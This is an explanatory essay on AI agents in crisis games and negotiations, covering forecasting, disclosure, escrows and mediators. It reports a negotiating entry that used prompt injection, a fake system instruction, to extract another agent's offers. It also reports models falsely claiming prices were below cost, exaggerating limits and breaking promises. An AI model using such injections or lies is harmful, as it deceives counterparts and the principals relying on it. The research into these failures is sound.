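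GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games against the other models and won six of its eight games with deadlines. With so few games, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. But its average move also rose, from 78 points in the open-ended games to 200 in the games with deadlines.

The deadline may not be the only cause of this change. Payne set deadlines in only some scenarios, and some of those also used more alarming language. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". The average moves of Claude (187 and 198) and Gemini (183 and 180) barely changed between the two kinds of game.

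A simpler game isolates the effect of knowing when the game will end. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had two copies of a model choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. Any attack ended the game, and a side did best if it attacked while the other did nothing. When the models didn't know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in an attack. When they knew it would last exactly ten periods, all 80 games did. Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked when the length was unknown but attacked in every game when it was known.

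If there is no next period, players have no retaliation to fear and no future cooperation to protect, so GPT-5.2's change doesn't need a special explanation based on its character. But this logic doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 waited until turn 19. In Chupilkin's ten-period games, most of the attacks came in the first period and only one came in the last.

### Did GPT-5.2 expect Claude to share its restraint?

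Payne attributes some of GPT-5.2's errors to projection, which means assuming that an opponent reasons as you do. In low-level confrontations, Claude usually did what it announced. In more serious ones, it often went further, exceeding its announcements in 70% of its moves between 200 and 500 points and 60% of those above 500. GPT-5.2 took one such pattern as a sign of "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks GPT-5.2 couldn't recognize that Claude was exceeding its announcements on purpose because GPT-5.2 itself valued consistency and restraint.

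If this is right, agents with different national values could misjudge each other's resolve. A government's agent that didn't consider some territory worth a war might assume that its opponent didn't either, and push too far.

People also sometimes project their own preferences onto others. In a classic set of experiments from 1977, summarised in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), Ross and colleagues asked 504 Stanford students to make choices, such as whether to wear a sandwich board, and to estimate how many of their peers would choose the same. Students who chose an option tended to think it was more common than students who rejected it did. But in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), 73 participants alternated between making choices and predicting someone else's, and the preferences they attributed to the other person were not significantly related to their own.

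GPT-5.2's comments are weak evidence of projection. Elsewhere it wrote that Claude would "jump rungs when it suits them", so it could attribute escalation to deliberate choice. Claude, which was much less restrained, also blamed GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats on "poor self-awareness". The reflection step invited such remarks by asking each model how well its opponent understood its own abilities. GPT-5.2 may also have been partly right, since accidents sometimes pushed Claude's moves beyond what it had chosen.

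The forecasts are better evidence of whether models project their own tendencies onto opponents. If they do, a restrained model should expect too little aggression and an aggressive one too much. GPT-5.2 and Gemini fit this pattern, but Claude doesn't. Its average move in open-ended games was the most aggressive of the three, yet its forecasts had almost no bias.

GPT-5.2 could also have underestimated Claude without projecting anything onto it. If it expected Claude to repeat its last move, it would guess too low whenever Claude was escalating. For example, if Claude chose 80, 175, 350 and then 850, those forecasts would be too low by 95, 175 and 500. GPT-5.2 would make the same kind of error if it relied on Claude's past announcements to judge its intentions. Payne doesn't compare the models' forecasts with a simple rule that predicts the opponent will repeat its last move, so we can't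 tell how much their reasoning about opponents improved those forecasts.

The models also faced different opponents. GPT-5.2 had to predict Claude in six games, while Claude predicted a copy of itself in only one, which lasted seven turns. Some of GPT-5.2's bias may come from facing a hard-to-predict opponent.

Researchers could directly test whether GPT-5.2 projects its own choices onto opponents by giving all three models the same record of a game and asking each to forecast the same opponent's next move. They would then put each model in that opponent's position and ask what it would do. If GPT-5.2 is projecting, its forecasts should match its own choices, even when the record suggests a different move.

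### When two copies of a model trust each other

The game between two Claude agents suggests that agents aren't always safer when they read each other correctly. Each Claude agent rated the other's announcements as highly credible, yet they reached nuclear-level moves by turn 4, and one of them had won by turn 7.

An agent can trust its opponent's announcements and still mispredict its moves, and Payne doesn't report forecast errors for this game separately. On the last turn, one Claude agent chose 850 points and the other chose 350, so the loser may well have been surprised.

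But even perfect forecasts might not have kept the peace. If one side knows that the other will choose 175, the obvious response is to choose something higher, because the more aggressive move gains territory. An opponent that foresees this has reason to go higher still. In Fearon's model, states that agree about who would win always have a peaceful division that both prefer to war. Players in Payne's game have much less reason to look for one. Fighting wears down both armies, but the result depends on territory, which one side gains only if the other loses it.

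The models also never made a concession in 21 games, although the list of moves included eight, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest move they made was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which they chose 45 times.

Two GPT-5.2 agents also found each other highly credible, but their game lasted the full 40 turns and neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The result may depend on what each agent believes the other will do, since an agent has less to fear from waiting if it expects its opponent to hold back than if it expects an attack.

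Each kind of game was played only once, and the scenarios differed. The Claude agents played a rising power challenging a declining one, and their instructions presented the crisis as the rising power's moment to act. The GPT-5.2 agents had to reassure allies. Two Gemini agents, which didn't trust each other, reached nuclear-level moves on the first turn, and their game ended in nine turns.

The game GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself allows a rough comparison of matched and mixed pairs. Its 40 turns produced 80 of the model's roughly 280 forecasts. If the errors in that game averaged zero, which seems plausible because nothing dramatic happened, GPT-5.2's bias when forecasting the other two models was about 60 points, compared with 43 across all its forecasts. It would then have predicted a copy of itself better than it predicted a different model, though a calm game is also easier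 to predict. Payne has published the full results, so anyone could check this for all three models.

### Would the same models behave this way in another crisis?

An agent that had studied Payne's open-ended games would expect GPT-5.2 to be restrained and Claude to be aggressive. But in Chupilkin's games, the related model GPT-5 was the most aggressive of four models, with 96% of its games ending in an attack. Sonnet was the least aggressive, at 33%.

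The same version of GPT-5.2 can also behave very differently. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win and that the opponent could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear strike in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the language and the situation, even when its side was already winning comfortably.

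Language mattered much more for some other models. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. An opponent that had seen Claude play only in English would have badly overestimated its willingness to strike in Japanese, though Touchent didn't ask the models to make such predictions.

The roles that Payne assigned may also have affected how models judged each other. The model playing Alpha was told that its own leader was cautious and that Beta's leader was erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. The model playing Beta was told that its own leader was unpredictable and that Alpha's leader was inexperienced and obsessed with credibility. Some of the models' assessments of their opponents closely resemble these descriptions. Payne points out that each model played both sides and kept its distinctive behaviour,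 but the published forecast errors are not reported separately for each role.

These roles were the closest thing to national values in the tournament. The two states were fictional, and all three models came from American companies, so the differences between the models can't show how an American model would misjudge a Chinese one. Newer models have since replaced all three.

An agent that learned from a real government's public statements might overestimate its resolve, the opposite of GPT-5.2's error in Payne's games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if adversaries believe their threats. Officials express more doubt in private, but model developers can't collect those statements. Panda and Reddie also warn that games between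 models provide evidence about models, not about the people who would make decisions in a real crisis.

### Models and students in the same roles

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with teams of students at American universities. The students had played governments and organisations in four simulations, including one about Taiwan and one about Greenland and the Arctic. In each round, a team chose one economic, one security and one political action from short lists. The researchers gave the models the same background material and lists, and counted how often the models chose the same action as the students.

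| Model | Agreement in round 1 | Agreement in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Based on these figures, a model that predicted the students' choices by projection, assuming they would choose as it would, would have been right about half the time at best in the first round and a third of the time in the second. Each list had three to six options, so random guessing would have been right 17% to 33% of the time, and projection would have been hardly better than that in the second round.

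A difference in procedure may partly explain the fall in the second round. The students heard and discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas the published prompt asked the models for their choices in both rounds in a single answer. If the models didn't know how the first round had turned out, they were responding to a different situation from the one the students faced.

Low agreement also doesn't prove that the models misunderstood people, because Solopova and colleagues compared each model's choice with that of one student team, and another team might have chosen differently. The models' nationality didn't explain the results either. The American model Grok agreed with the students least in the first round, below the Chinese model Qwen, while the French model Mistral was close to ChatGPT, another American model.

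The models mostly gave cooperative reasons for their choices, most often that they wanted to keep the situation stable and avoid escalation, even though they chose more severe actions in the second round. A human opponent who judged them by their explanations might underestimate how far they would go. The experiment didn't test this, because neither the students nor the models had to predict the other's next move.

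## Questions, disclosure and other ways for agents to inform each other

In Payne's crisis games, each side saw the other's announcement only after both had moved, which was too late to correct a forecast. Most negotiations let the parties ask questions, make several offers and show each other documents before either commits. Two governments' agents can do all of this without a mediator. Each government can also brief its own agent on the counterpart's culture.

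### Friendly agents and questions

In February 2025, researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins ran the largest experiment on tone, a competition in which participants from more than 40 countries each wrote a prompt for a negotiating agent. The agents then held over 180,000 negotiations about the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that agents with warm prompts, which made them friendly and attentive to the other side's needs, consistently did better than agents with cold prompts.

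Warmer agents reached deals more often, and agents that asked questions and expressed gratitude both reached more deals and got more out of them. Dominance mainly helped agents claim value, but dominant agents had longer conversations that more often ended without a deal. One entry, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics, and other agents walked away from it so often that it claimed little value overall. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get the best possible terms. It was good at both reaching deals and claiming value.

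A question can reveal what the other side cares about, but the organisers measured the agents' results, not what they believed about each other. The warm agents may have done well simply because they kept their counterparts talking, which is how Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, explains the result in Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Curhan expects warmth to matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and needs a deal. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the warm prompts may also have been better in other ways.

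Questions can also extract more information than the counterpart's principal would want to reveal. One entry, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection. It sent the other agent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening offer to its final one, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. An agent that answers every question honestly needs protection from this kind of request.

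### Several offers at once

An agent can learn the other side's priorities without asking, by offering a choice of packages that it values equally itself. Suppose the seller in the electricity sale could give the buyer priority in a winter shortage, which would cost the seller 10.

| Package | Price | Winter priority | Value to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | Seller keeps it | 75 |
| B | 85 | Buyer gets it | 75 |

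The seller asks which package the buyer prefers. If winter priority is worth 30 to the buyer, B is better for it by 20. That is true whether the buyer would pay at most 100 for the power alone or only 80, because the choice depends on the difference between the packages. The seller learns that priority is worth more than 10 to the buyer, but the preference doesn't reveal the buyer's limit. (Signing B would reveal slightly more, namely that the whole package is worth at least 85 to the buyer.)

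A buyer could pretend to prefer A and hope to get winter priority later for a small concession. But if the seller can hold the buyer to its choice, the buyer loses 20 by pretending. A choice between real offers is therefore better evidence of the buyer's preferences than an answer to a question.

This method might have helped the buyer that kept raising its offer for the battlefield substation. The buyer valued control of the substation at 40, so it could have offered a choice between 75 for the power alone and 115 for the power and the substation. If the seller chose the power alone, the buyer would learn that control was worth at least 40 to the seller, so no sale of control could benefit both sides. The seller wouldn't have to explain the battle, although the second package might still offend it.

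*Multiple Equivalent Simultaneous Offers (MESOs) Reduce the Negotiator Dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments with people that compared opening with a choice of packages to opening with a single package. The people who offered a choice got better terms, partly because recipients thought they were more sincere about reaching an agreement. Joint gains also rose, because a set of packages was more likely to include one that suited the recipient. The Program on Negotiation's *The Value of Making Several Offers in Business Negotiations* gives the example of a company that offered the same software for $1 million payable in 30 days or $1.5 million payable in 120 days. A customer that chose to pay more later was probably short of cash.

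The offering agent has to know how much each issue is worth to its principal. Medvec and Galinsky point out in *Putting More on the Table* that making equivalent offers requires a scoring system that can compare very different issues. NegoMate, which won the MIT competition, evaluated the importance of each issue before every one of its nearly 400 negotiations. A ministry's agent can do this only if the ministry has given it the necessary information.

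The recipient may also choose badly. *Panacea or Pandora's Box?* argues that people facing several options often fail to pick the one worth most to them. The seller would then infer the wrong priorities even from a sincere choice. Language models might make fewer of these mistakes than people, or different ones. An experimenter could check this by assigning a model a value for each option and seeing whether it picks the best one.

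### Giving each side the other's limit

Agents could also tell each other their limits. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested what truthful disclosure would do by putting the information directly into the agents' instructions. Ten models bargained with copies of themselves over a single price, exchanging up to two, four or six messages. Each agent knew its own limit. Depending on the condition, it was told nothing else, that a profitable price existed, or the other side's exact limit.

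Erdogan and colleagues scored each result by how evenly it divided the surplus. If the seller's limit is *c*, the buyer's is *v* and the price is *p*, then

score = 4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)².

With limits of 60 and 100, a price of 80 scores 1, a price of 70 scores 0.75 and a price of 62 scores 0.19. No deal scores 0.

Some models made more deals when they were told the exact limits instead of only that a profitable price existed, but those deals were much less even. With four messages, GPT-5.1's deal rate rose from 70% to 93%, while the average score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, Grok 4.7's deal rate rose from 80% to 100%, while the average score fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Grok sellers that knew the buyer's limit took 98.7% of the surplus when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did.

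Other models used the same information differently. With six messages, seven of the ten models scored higher overall when they knew the exact limits. GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

Erdogan and colleagues also paired four different models with one another. When the bargaining range was at most 15 wide, exact limits raised the scores of all six combinations, by 8 to 78 points out of 100. When it was more than 35 wide, exact limits lowered the scores of the three combinations that included GPT-5.1 by 13 to 28 points and slightly raised the others. Agents that have to guess can easily miss a narrow range, while a wide one leaves more to fight over. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) found a similar pattern in people. More information raised agreement rates when the surplus was small, but it could also backfire by encouraging risk-taking and conflict.

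All four models in the mixed pairs come from American companies and had no national values to represent. The results show that the effect of disclosure depends on which models are paired, but they don't show whether it would help agents with different values.

Exact information about priorities had mixed effects too. In a trading game with two goods, agents knew either how the other side ranked the goods or exactly how much it valued each. Knowing the exact values raised Claude Sonnet 5's total gains from 72% to 86% of the maximum but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 98% to 91%. GPT-6 Sol then made more counteroffers that increased its own gain but shrank the total. With ten goods, where good trades are harder to find, knowing the exact values helped nine of the ten models.

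Conversation can replace some of this disclosure. When GPT-5.1 agents started with no information about each other's values, raising the message limit from two to twelve increased their gains by 31 percentage points. When they knew each other's exact values, the increase was only 3 points. Longer conversations also allowed more proposals, so the agents may have gained from extra attempts as well as from what they learned.

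Knowing the other side's limit can even hurt an agent. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) told one agent the other's exact limit and told the other agent only a range. The agents bargained over several rounds of Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-price rule, sending a message with each price. With all five models, the less informed agent got the larger share of the surplus. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer got 32% when only it knew the other side's limit and 70% when only the seller did. In the electricity sale, the buyer would pay about 87 in the first case and 72 in the second.

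The uninformed agents opened with demands beyond the other side's limit in about two-thirds of the negotiations, while the informed agents opened with milder demands and conceded more. As in TERMS-Bench, correct beliefs helped little unless agents had a strategy for using them.

### Claims that nobody can check

In a real negotiation, an agent usually has only the counterpart's own statements about what its limit is. Erdogan and colleagues describe a negotiation in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to sell for at least 22.4 and GPT-5.1 could pay up to 26.6, but neither knew the other's limit.

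GPT-5.1 offered 23.3, and Sonnet replied that its cost was higher and asked for 45. GPT-5.1 then offered 25. Sonnet correctly noted in its private reasoning that this would bring a profit of 2.6, but it told GPT-5.1 that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. GPT-5.1 reasoned that the seller's cost was "likely somewhat above 25" and made a last offer of 26. Sonnet refused, again saying the price was below its cost. At 26, the seller would have gained 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, but both got nothing.

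GPT-5.1's mistaken belief about the limit appears in its reasoning right after Sonnet's false claim. Erdogan and colleagues warn that a single conversation doesn't prove that the claim caused the belief or that Sonnet meant to deceive. They also describe a case in which a challenge helped. GPT-5.1 said that no beneficial trade existed, Gemini disputed this, and the two reached the best trade available.

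Claims about limits are unreliable because each side can get a better price by exaggerating. The risk of losing the deal discourages exaggeration somewhat, since an electricity seller that claimed a limit of 110 and stuck to it would sell nothing.

In tests by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, informed agents exaggerated and their uninformed counterparts partly believed them. Another model rated the informed agents' honesty at close to 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. It rated the uninformed agents' trust between 2.3 and 2.7, where 3 means tending to trust without pushing back. Training a small Qwen model to maximise its profit made it bargain better but less honestly. A firm that trains its agent this way may get better prices at first, but counterparts that learn about the training will have less reason to believe what the agent says.

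*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) summarises older theory that free, non-binding messages can be informative if the two sides' interests are sufficiently aligned. The electricity agents' interests conflict over the price but partly align on other issues. If both governments want the meter on the seller's side of the border, both gain from saying so. A claim that winter priority matters more than the start date is less reliable, because an agent may exaggerate an issue's importance to get more for conceding it. But it's still more believable than a claim about a limit, since an agent that misstates its priorities may end up with a contract that suits it less well.

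Offers can be more informative than words because a misleading offer may leave the sender worse off. In the supply negotiations that Liang and Xu ran, buyers expecting to sell about 80 units opened with orders of 77.8 on average, and those expecting to sell about 40 opened with 41.6. A seller could therefore have inferred demand from the opening order. In about 14% of turns, the high-demand buyers' reasoning showed an intention to pass as low-demand buyers, but a buyer that ordered only 40 units would have had nothing to sell to the rest of its customers.

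Lorè and colleagues tested whether non-binding messages make models behave more consistently. Four small models played ten-round games in which each player chose between two options, and in some games each player sent a one-sentence message before every choice. Players switched options between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Both players also chose the cooperative option more often in games with messages.

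The researchers compared 96 combinations of model, game and setting. Messages made play significantly more consistent in 71 and less consistent in five. All five presented the game as a social or team situation. When the game was about international relations, messages made play more consistent in 13 of 16 combinations and less consistent in none.

A forecaster that expected each player to repeat its last choice would have been wrong 64% of the time without messages and 19% with them. But much of this improvement came from two models that switched choices almost every round when they had no messages, a pattern that a better forecaster could have learned. Unrelated filler text also made some models more consistent, so part of the effect didn't come from learning the other side's intentions. The researchers didn't test whether players did what they said they would, and the games had no hidden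 limits.

### What verification would add

If agents could prove their limits, staying silent would also reveal information. Suppose a seller's limit could be 60, 70, 80 or 90, and every seller can prove its limit at no cost. A seller with a limit of 90 would do so, because the proof justifies a high price. The buyer would then infer that a silent seller's limit is at most 80, so a seller at 80 would have a reason to prove its limit too. The same reasoning continues down to 60, a process economists call unravelling. A government that wanted to keep its limit private would reveal it by refusing to prove it.

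Some parts of a limit are easier to prove than others. The seller can show the third country's offer of 60, and the buyer can show what its coal plants cost to run. But no document can prove that a government dislikes depending on a rival enough to make its limit 85 rather than 100. The part of a limit that comes from national values is therefore the hardest to verify, and it also seems to be the part a foreign agent is most likely to misjudge.

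A government could prove what its AI agent's instructions contain. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor. They keep data hidden even from the computer's operator, prevent tampering, and can prove to an outsider which code is running. A ministry selling something could use one to prove that its agent's prompt sets a minimum price of 80. This wouldn't prove that the ministry would refuse 60, because it could have written a false limit into the prompt. It also wouldn't prove that the agent will keep to its limit, since the agent that overpaid for an iPhone exceeded its own.

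The same hardware can make it safer to disclose other secrets. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes a design for selling inventions. An inventor has to reveal an idea to sell it, but the buyer can then use it without paying. In this design, both sides' agents examine the invention inside the protected hardware. If they agree on a price, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes everything. Two governments' agents could examine a confidential fuel contract in the same way. But the governments would have to trust the hardware's maker, and a Chinese ministry might not accept the established versions, which come from Intel, AMD and Arm.

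Even perfect verification of limits wouldn't ensure a good division of the surplus. Erdogan and colleagues put true limits in the instructions, but GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 still reached very uneven deals after learning them. The two models divided the surplus more evenly when they knew only that a profitable price existed. To learn only that, agents would need a mediator or some way to compare their limits without revealing them.

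### Briefing an agent on its counterpart's culture

A principal can also give its agent information about how people from the other country usually negotiate. *A Cultural Sensitive Agent for Human-Computer Negotiation* (Haim, Gal and colleagues, 2012) tested such an agent against 157 people in Lebanon, the United States and Israel. Players crossed a board by spending coloured chips and traded for the colours they lacked. Their agreements weren't binding, so a player could promise three chips and send none.

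The agent learned from earlier games in each country how likely people were to accept an offer and how fully they kept their promises. On a scale where 1 means sending everything promised, people's reliability in those games averaged 0.67 in Lebanon, 0.46 in Israel and 0.29 in the United States. The agent used these predictions to choose its offers and how many chips to send.

| Country | People tested | Agent's average score | People's average score |
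|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | 48 | 132.6 | 94.9 |
| United States | 46 | 192.6 | 75.8 |
| Israel | 63 | 152.8 | 97.9 |

An earlier agent had no data about either country it played in and could only adapt during the game. Gal, Kraus and colleagues report in *An Adaptive Agent for Negotiating with People in Different Cultures* that it outscored Americans but lost to people in Lebanon, who took advantage of it because it overestimated their reliability. Comparing the two agents suggests that country data help. But the newer agent also made decisions differently, and Haim and colleagues didn't test it without the country data, so we can't tell how much of its success came from the data.

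The newer agent also won partly by breaking its promises. Its reliability in the American games was 0.19, compared with 0.60 for the people it played. In one Lebanese game, it had learned that people there usually kept their word, so it accepted the chips it needed to reach its goal and sent none in return. Governments that trade every year couldn't do this for long. Both players could also see the whole board and each other's chips, so the experiment tested predictions about the other side's next move, not about a hidden limit.

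A briefing can be out of date or drawn from the wrong situation. Americans who didn't need the other player's help had a reliability of 0.10 in the earlier games and 0.69 in the test. Haim and colleagues think people in this role were responding to the new agent, which was more reliable when it needed their help. If so, the old figure described only how Americans had treated their earlier counterpart.

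An agent can correct a bad briefing as it negotiates, but this takes time. Haim and colleagues' agent kept a running estimate of the other player's reliability in which the latest round counted for 30%. If such an estimate started at 0.10 and the other player's true reliability was 0.69, it would reach only 0.49 after three rounds. Some of the games in Lebanon lasted about three rounds, and a one-off sale could also end before the agent had corrected its estimate.

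Even an accurate average can mislead an agent about an individual. Suppose buyers from one country have limits between 70 and 110, averaging 90, and buyers from another have limits between 80 and 120, averaging 100. Knowing the buyer's country improves the seller's first guess by a few points on average, but the guess can still be 20 too high or too low. A seller that doesn't revise that guess is stereotyping, and will treat a buyer from the first country whose limit is 110 as if it could pay only 90. A safer briefing would include the spread as well as the average and tell the agent to rely more on the counterpart's own offers as they arrive. *Identifying Culture and Leveraging Cultural Differences for Negotiation Agents* (2012) explores another approach, inferring negotiators' cultures from transcripts instead of assuming them in advance.

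A briefing on an AI counterpart may be more useful if it covers the agent's model, language and instructions rather than its country. In the English and Korean sales, buyers with the same instruction reached deals at very different rates depending on their model and language. The principal would have to update the briefing whenever the developer released a new version of the model. The other government may have good reason to hide details about its agent, so the briefing might have to rely on guesses unless trusted hardware could prove what the agent was running.

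## Mediators, sealed limits and agreed fairness rules

Questions, disclosures and briefings can improve an agent's guesses about its counterpart. Governments can also adopt rules that leave their agents with less to guess. A third party can compare the two sides' limits in secret, a mediator can report how firm the other side is, and the governments can agree beforehand on what counts as a fair division.

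### Comparing limits in secret

In a settlement escrow, each side secretly gives a third party a figure. If the figures overlap, the third party sets the price at the midpoint. If they don't, it announces only that there is no deal. *Settlement Escrows* (Miller and Gertner, 1994) proposed this for lawsuits, with a court clerk as the third party.

In the electricity sale, with limits of 60 and 100, the result depends on the figures the two sides submit.

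| Seller's figure | Buyer's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | Deal at 80 |
| 75 | 100 | Deal at 87.5 |
| 75 | 85 | Deal at 80 |
| 85 | 80 | No deal; both lose a surplus of 40 |

Each dollar the seller adds to its figure raises the price by 50 cents, as long as the figures still overlap. The buyer has the same reason to submit less than 100. In the last row, both figures are inside the bargaining range, but the deal still fails. An escrow used alone applies the sealed-price rule that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied, so by Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, no version of it can secure every worthwhile deal.

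Miller and Gertner proposed adding the escrow to ordinary bargaining, so the two sides can keep talking if it fails. The escrow helps because it keeps offers secret. If the seller openly offers 70, the buyer learns that the seller's limit is at most 70 and may reply with 62. A seller that expects this will open at 95 instead. The seller can submit 70 more safely in an escrow, because a buyer that submitted 50 and hears that there is no deal learns only that the seller's figure was above 50, which it probably expected. A buyer that submitted 90 would learn much more from a failure, so an agent can't discover much about its counterpart without making a serious offer itself.

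Their model of a lawsuit shows how this can save money. Only the claimant knows how much a court would award. Suppose the award is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, preparing the case costs each side 5, and a trial costs each side another 10. Without an escrow, claimants make no early offer, because a modest one would reveal a weak claim. Just before trial the defendant offers 10, and the 20% of claimants with the weakest claims accept.

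With an escrow, the defendant can submit 15 at the start. Claimants with claims below 10 submit 15 too and settle immediately. If the case doesn't settle, the defendant concludes that the claim is worth more than 10 and later offers 20, which claimants with claims of up to 30 accept. The share of cases that go to trial falls from 80% to 70%, and each side's average legal costs fall from 13 to 11.5. But the model also has an outcome in which nobody uses the escrow, because neither party has a reason to submit an offer if it expects the other not to. *Settlement escrows* (2004), a laboratory experiment based on this model, found significantly higher settlement rates with an escrow when one side had private information.

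Secrecy could also protect agents from some of their weaknesses. People tend to discount a concession because an opponent made it, and the first offer influences the offers that follow. In the car negotiations, language models also gave too much weight to the first price. An agent can't discount a hidden figure or be influenced by it, and the figure has no friendly or hostile tone.

AI agents would need a strict limit on attempts. If the seller kept its figure at 60, a buyer's agent could submit 50, 51, 52 and so on until it bought the power for 60. Miller and Gertner recommend a single attempt, and another only after the two sides have learned something new. Otherwise each side will hold back its reasonable figure for a later round.

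Governments that trade every year have a further problem, because the price reveals each side's submitted limit to the other. After a deal at 80, a buyer that submitted 100 can work out that the seller submitted 60 and use that in the next year's negotiation. This doesn't matter in a lawsuit, because the settlement ends the case.

Proposing an escrow can also look like weakness, since parties with weak cases gain most from one. Miller and Gertner therefore want courts to provide escrows automatically. Two governments could do something similar by writing an escrow into a trade treaty before either has a particular sale to negotiate.

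An escrow works best when only the price is in dispute. When other terms are also in dispute, Miller and Gertner suggest a menu of possible agreements, with each side submitting a separate figure for each one. In the electricity case, the menu could list the power alone and the power with the border substation. A seller that regards the substation's battlefield as sacred would submit no figure for the second package and would never see the buyer's offer of 110. Seeing the package on the menu might still offend the seller, but probably less than a series of rising bids would.

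No escrow can create a bargaining range that doesn't exist, for example when both sides are too optimistic about winning a war.

### When to believe a mediator

An escrow compares figures, but in a crisis the more dangerous error is often misjudging resolve. Kydd (2002), in *Which Side Are You On?*, asks when a state should believe a mediator's warning that its opponent will fight. The mediator in this model has its own sources, such as intelligence reports. If it only repeated what the opponent said, the opponent could bluff the mediator as easily as it could bluff anyone else.

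The earlier territorial dispute can serve as a simplified version of the model. State A knows only that state B would lose between 0 and 40 by fighting a war, so without a mediator it takes 60 out of 100 and runs a 25% risk of war.

Suppose a mediator can judge whether B is firm (war would cost it less than 20) or soft (more than 20), and is right 80% of the time. If A believes what the mediator says, these are the results:

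| Mediator's view of B | What it tells A | A takes | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | B is soft | 70 | 20% |
| Soft | B is firm | 52.5 | 2.5% |
| Firm | B is firm | 52.5 | 10% |
| Firm | B is soft | 70 | 80% |

A mediator that cares only about peace should always say that B is firm. A can work this out, so it ignores the warning and takes 60.

A mediator that also wants A to gain territory has a reason to tell A when it thinks B is soft, so A can believe its warnings when it thinks B is not. If the mediator values A's gains as much as A does and would lose 20 from a war, it does best by telling the truth whether or not B is soft, and the average risk of war falls from 25% to 15%. If it would lose almost nothing from a war, it would always urge A on, and A would have to ignore it again. Kydd concludes that a mediator must favour the side it is advising, but not too strongly.

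Credible mediation can also increase the risk of war. If A was going to be cautious anyway, an honest report that B is soft may persuade A to demand more.

Kydd illustrates the argument with two cases. In 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri answered, "The British won't fight." Haig sympathized with Britain, so he had reason to give this warning whether or not it was true. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to accept a deal over Kosovo. Russia sympathized with Serbia, so its warning about a NATO invasion was more believable. But NATO had been bombing Serbia for months by then, while Britain had only sent a fleet, so Milosevic had stronger evidence of his opponent's resolve than Galtieri had, whoever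 the mediator was.

Later research disagrees about mediator bias. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* argues that mediators succeed mainly by providing information about the parties' reservation points. In both its model and its conflict data, impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Kydd cites a study of crises between 1918 and 1988 in which challengers allied with the mediator did worse, as one would expect if they listened to its advice. But a mediator may also be able to pressure its ally, so the result doesn't show that the ally believed the mediator.

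Mediators may have other reasons to be honest. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that deception hurts democratic governments more because their media are more likely to expose it. Kydd's later paper, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that a biased mediator is ineffective at building trust between the two sides, although wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited bias. It may be hard to check whether a mediator deserves that reputation. If A takes 52.5 on a mediator's advice and B doesn't fight, nobody learns whether B would have tolerated 70.

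A mediator without its own sources of information may add nothing. *When is shuttle diplomacy worth the commute?* studies mediators that must get their information from the disputants. In its model, the disputants' incentive to lie to the mediator cancels any advantage of using one, and they could reach every mediated outcome by talking directly.

### Who would accept a mediator with a national lean?

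An AI mediator could be biased even though it has no territory or allies of its own. If its developer or operator told it to prevent war above all, it would have the same incentive to exaggerate as Kydd's peace-loving mediator. Both governments could ask to see its instructions, and trusted hardware could prove that it was running them. An instruction to report its honest estimate even when that raises the risk of war would remove one reason to doubt the mediator, though it wouldn't show how training had affected the estimate.

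By Kydd's reasoning, a Chinese model could be a credible adviser to Beijing about American resolve, and an American model to Washington about Chinese resolve. The governments might therefore do better with two mediators than with one that neither fully trusts. Each government would still have to let the other's preferred mediator take part. In Kydd's model, a state accepts a mediator that favours its opponent if refusing would look like an attempt to hide weakness, so the arrangement fails if refusal looks like strength instead.

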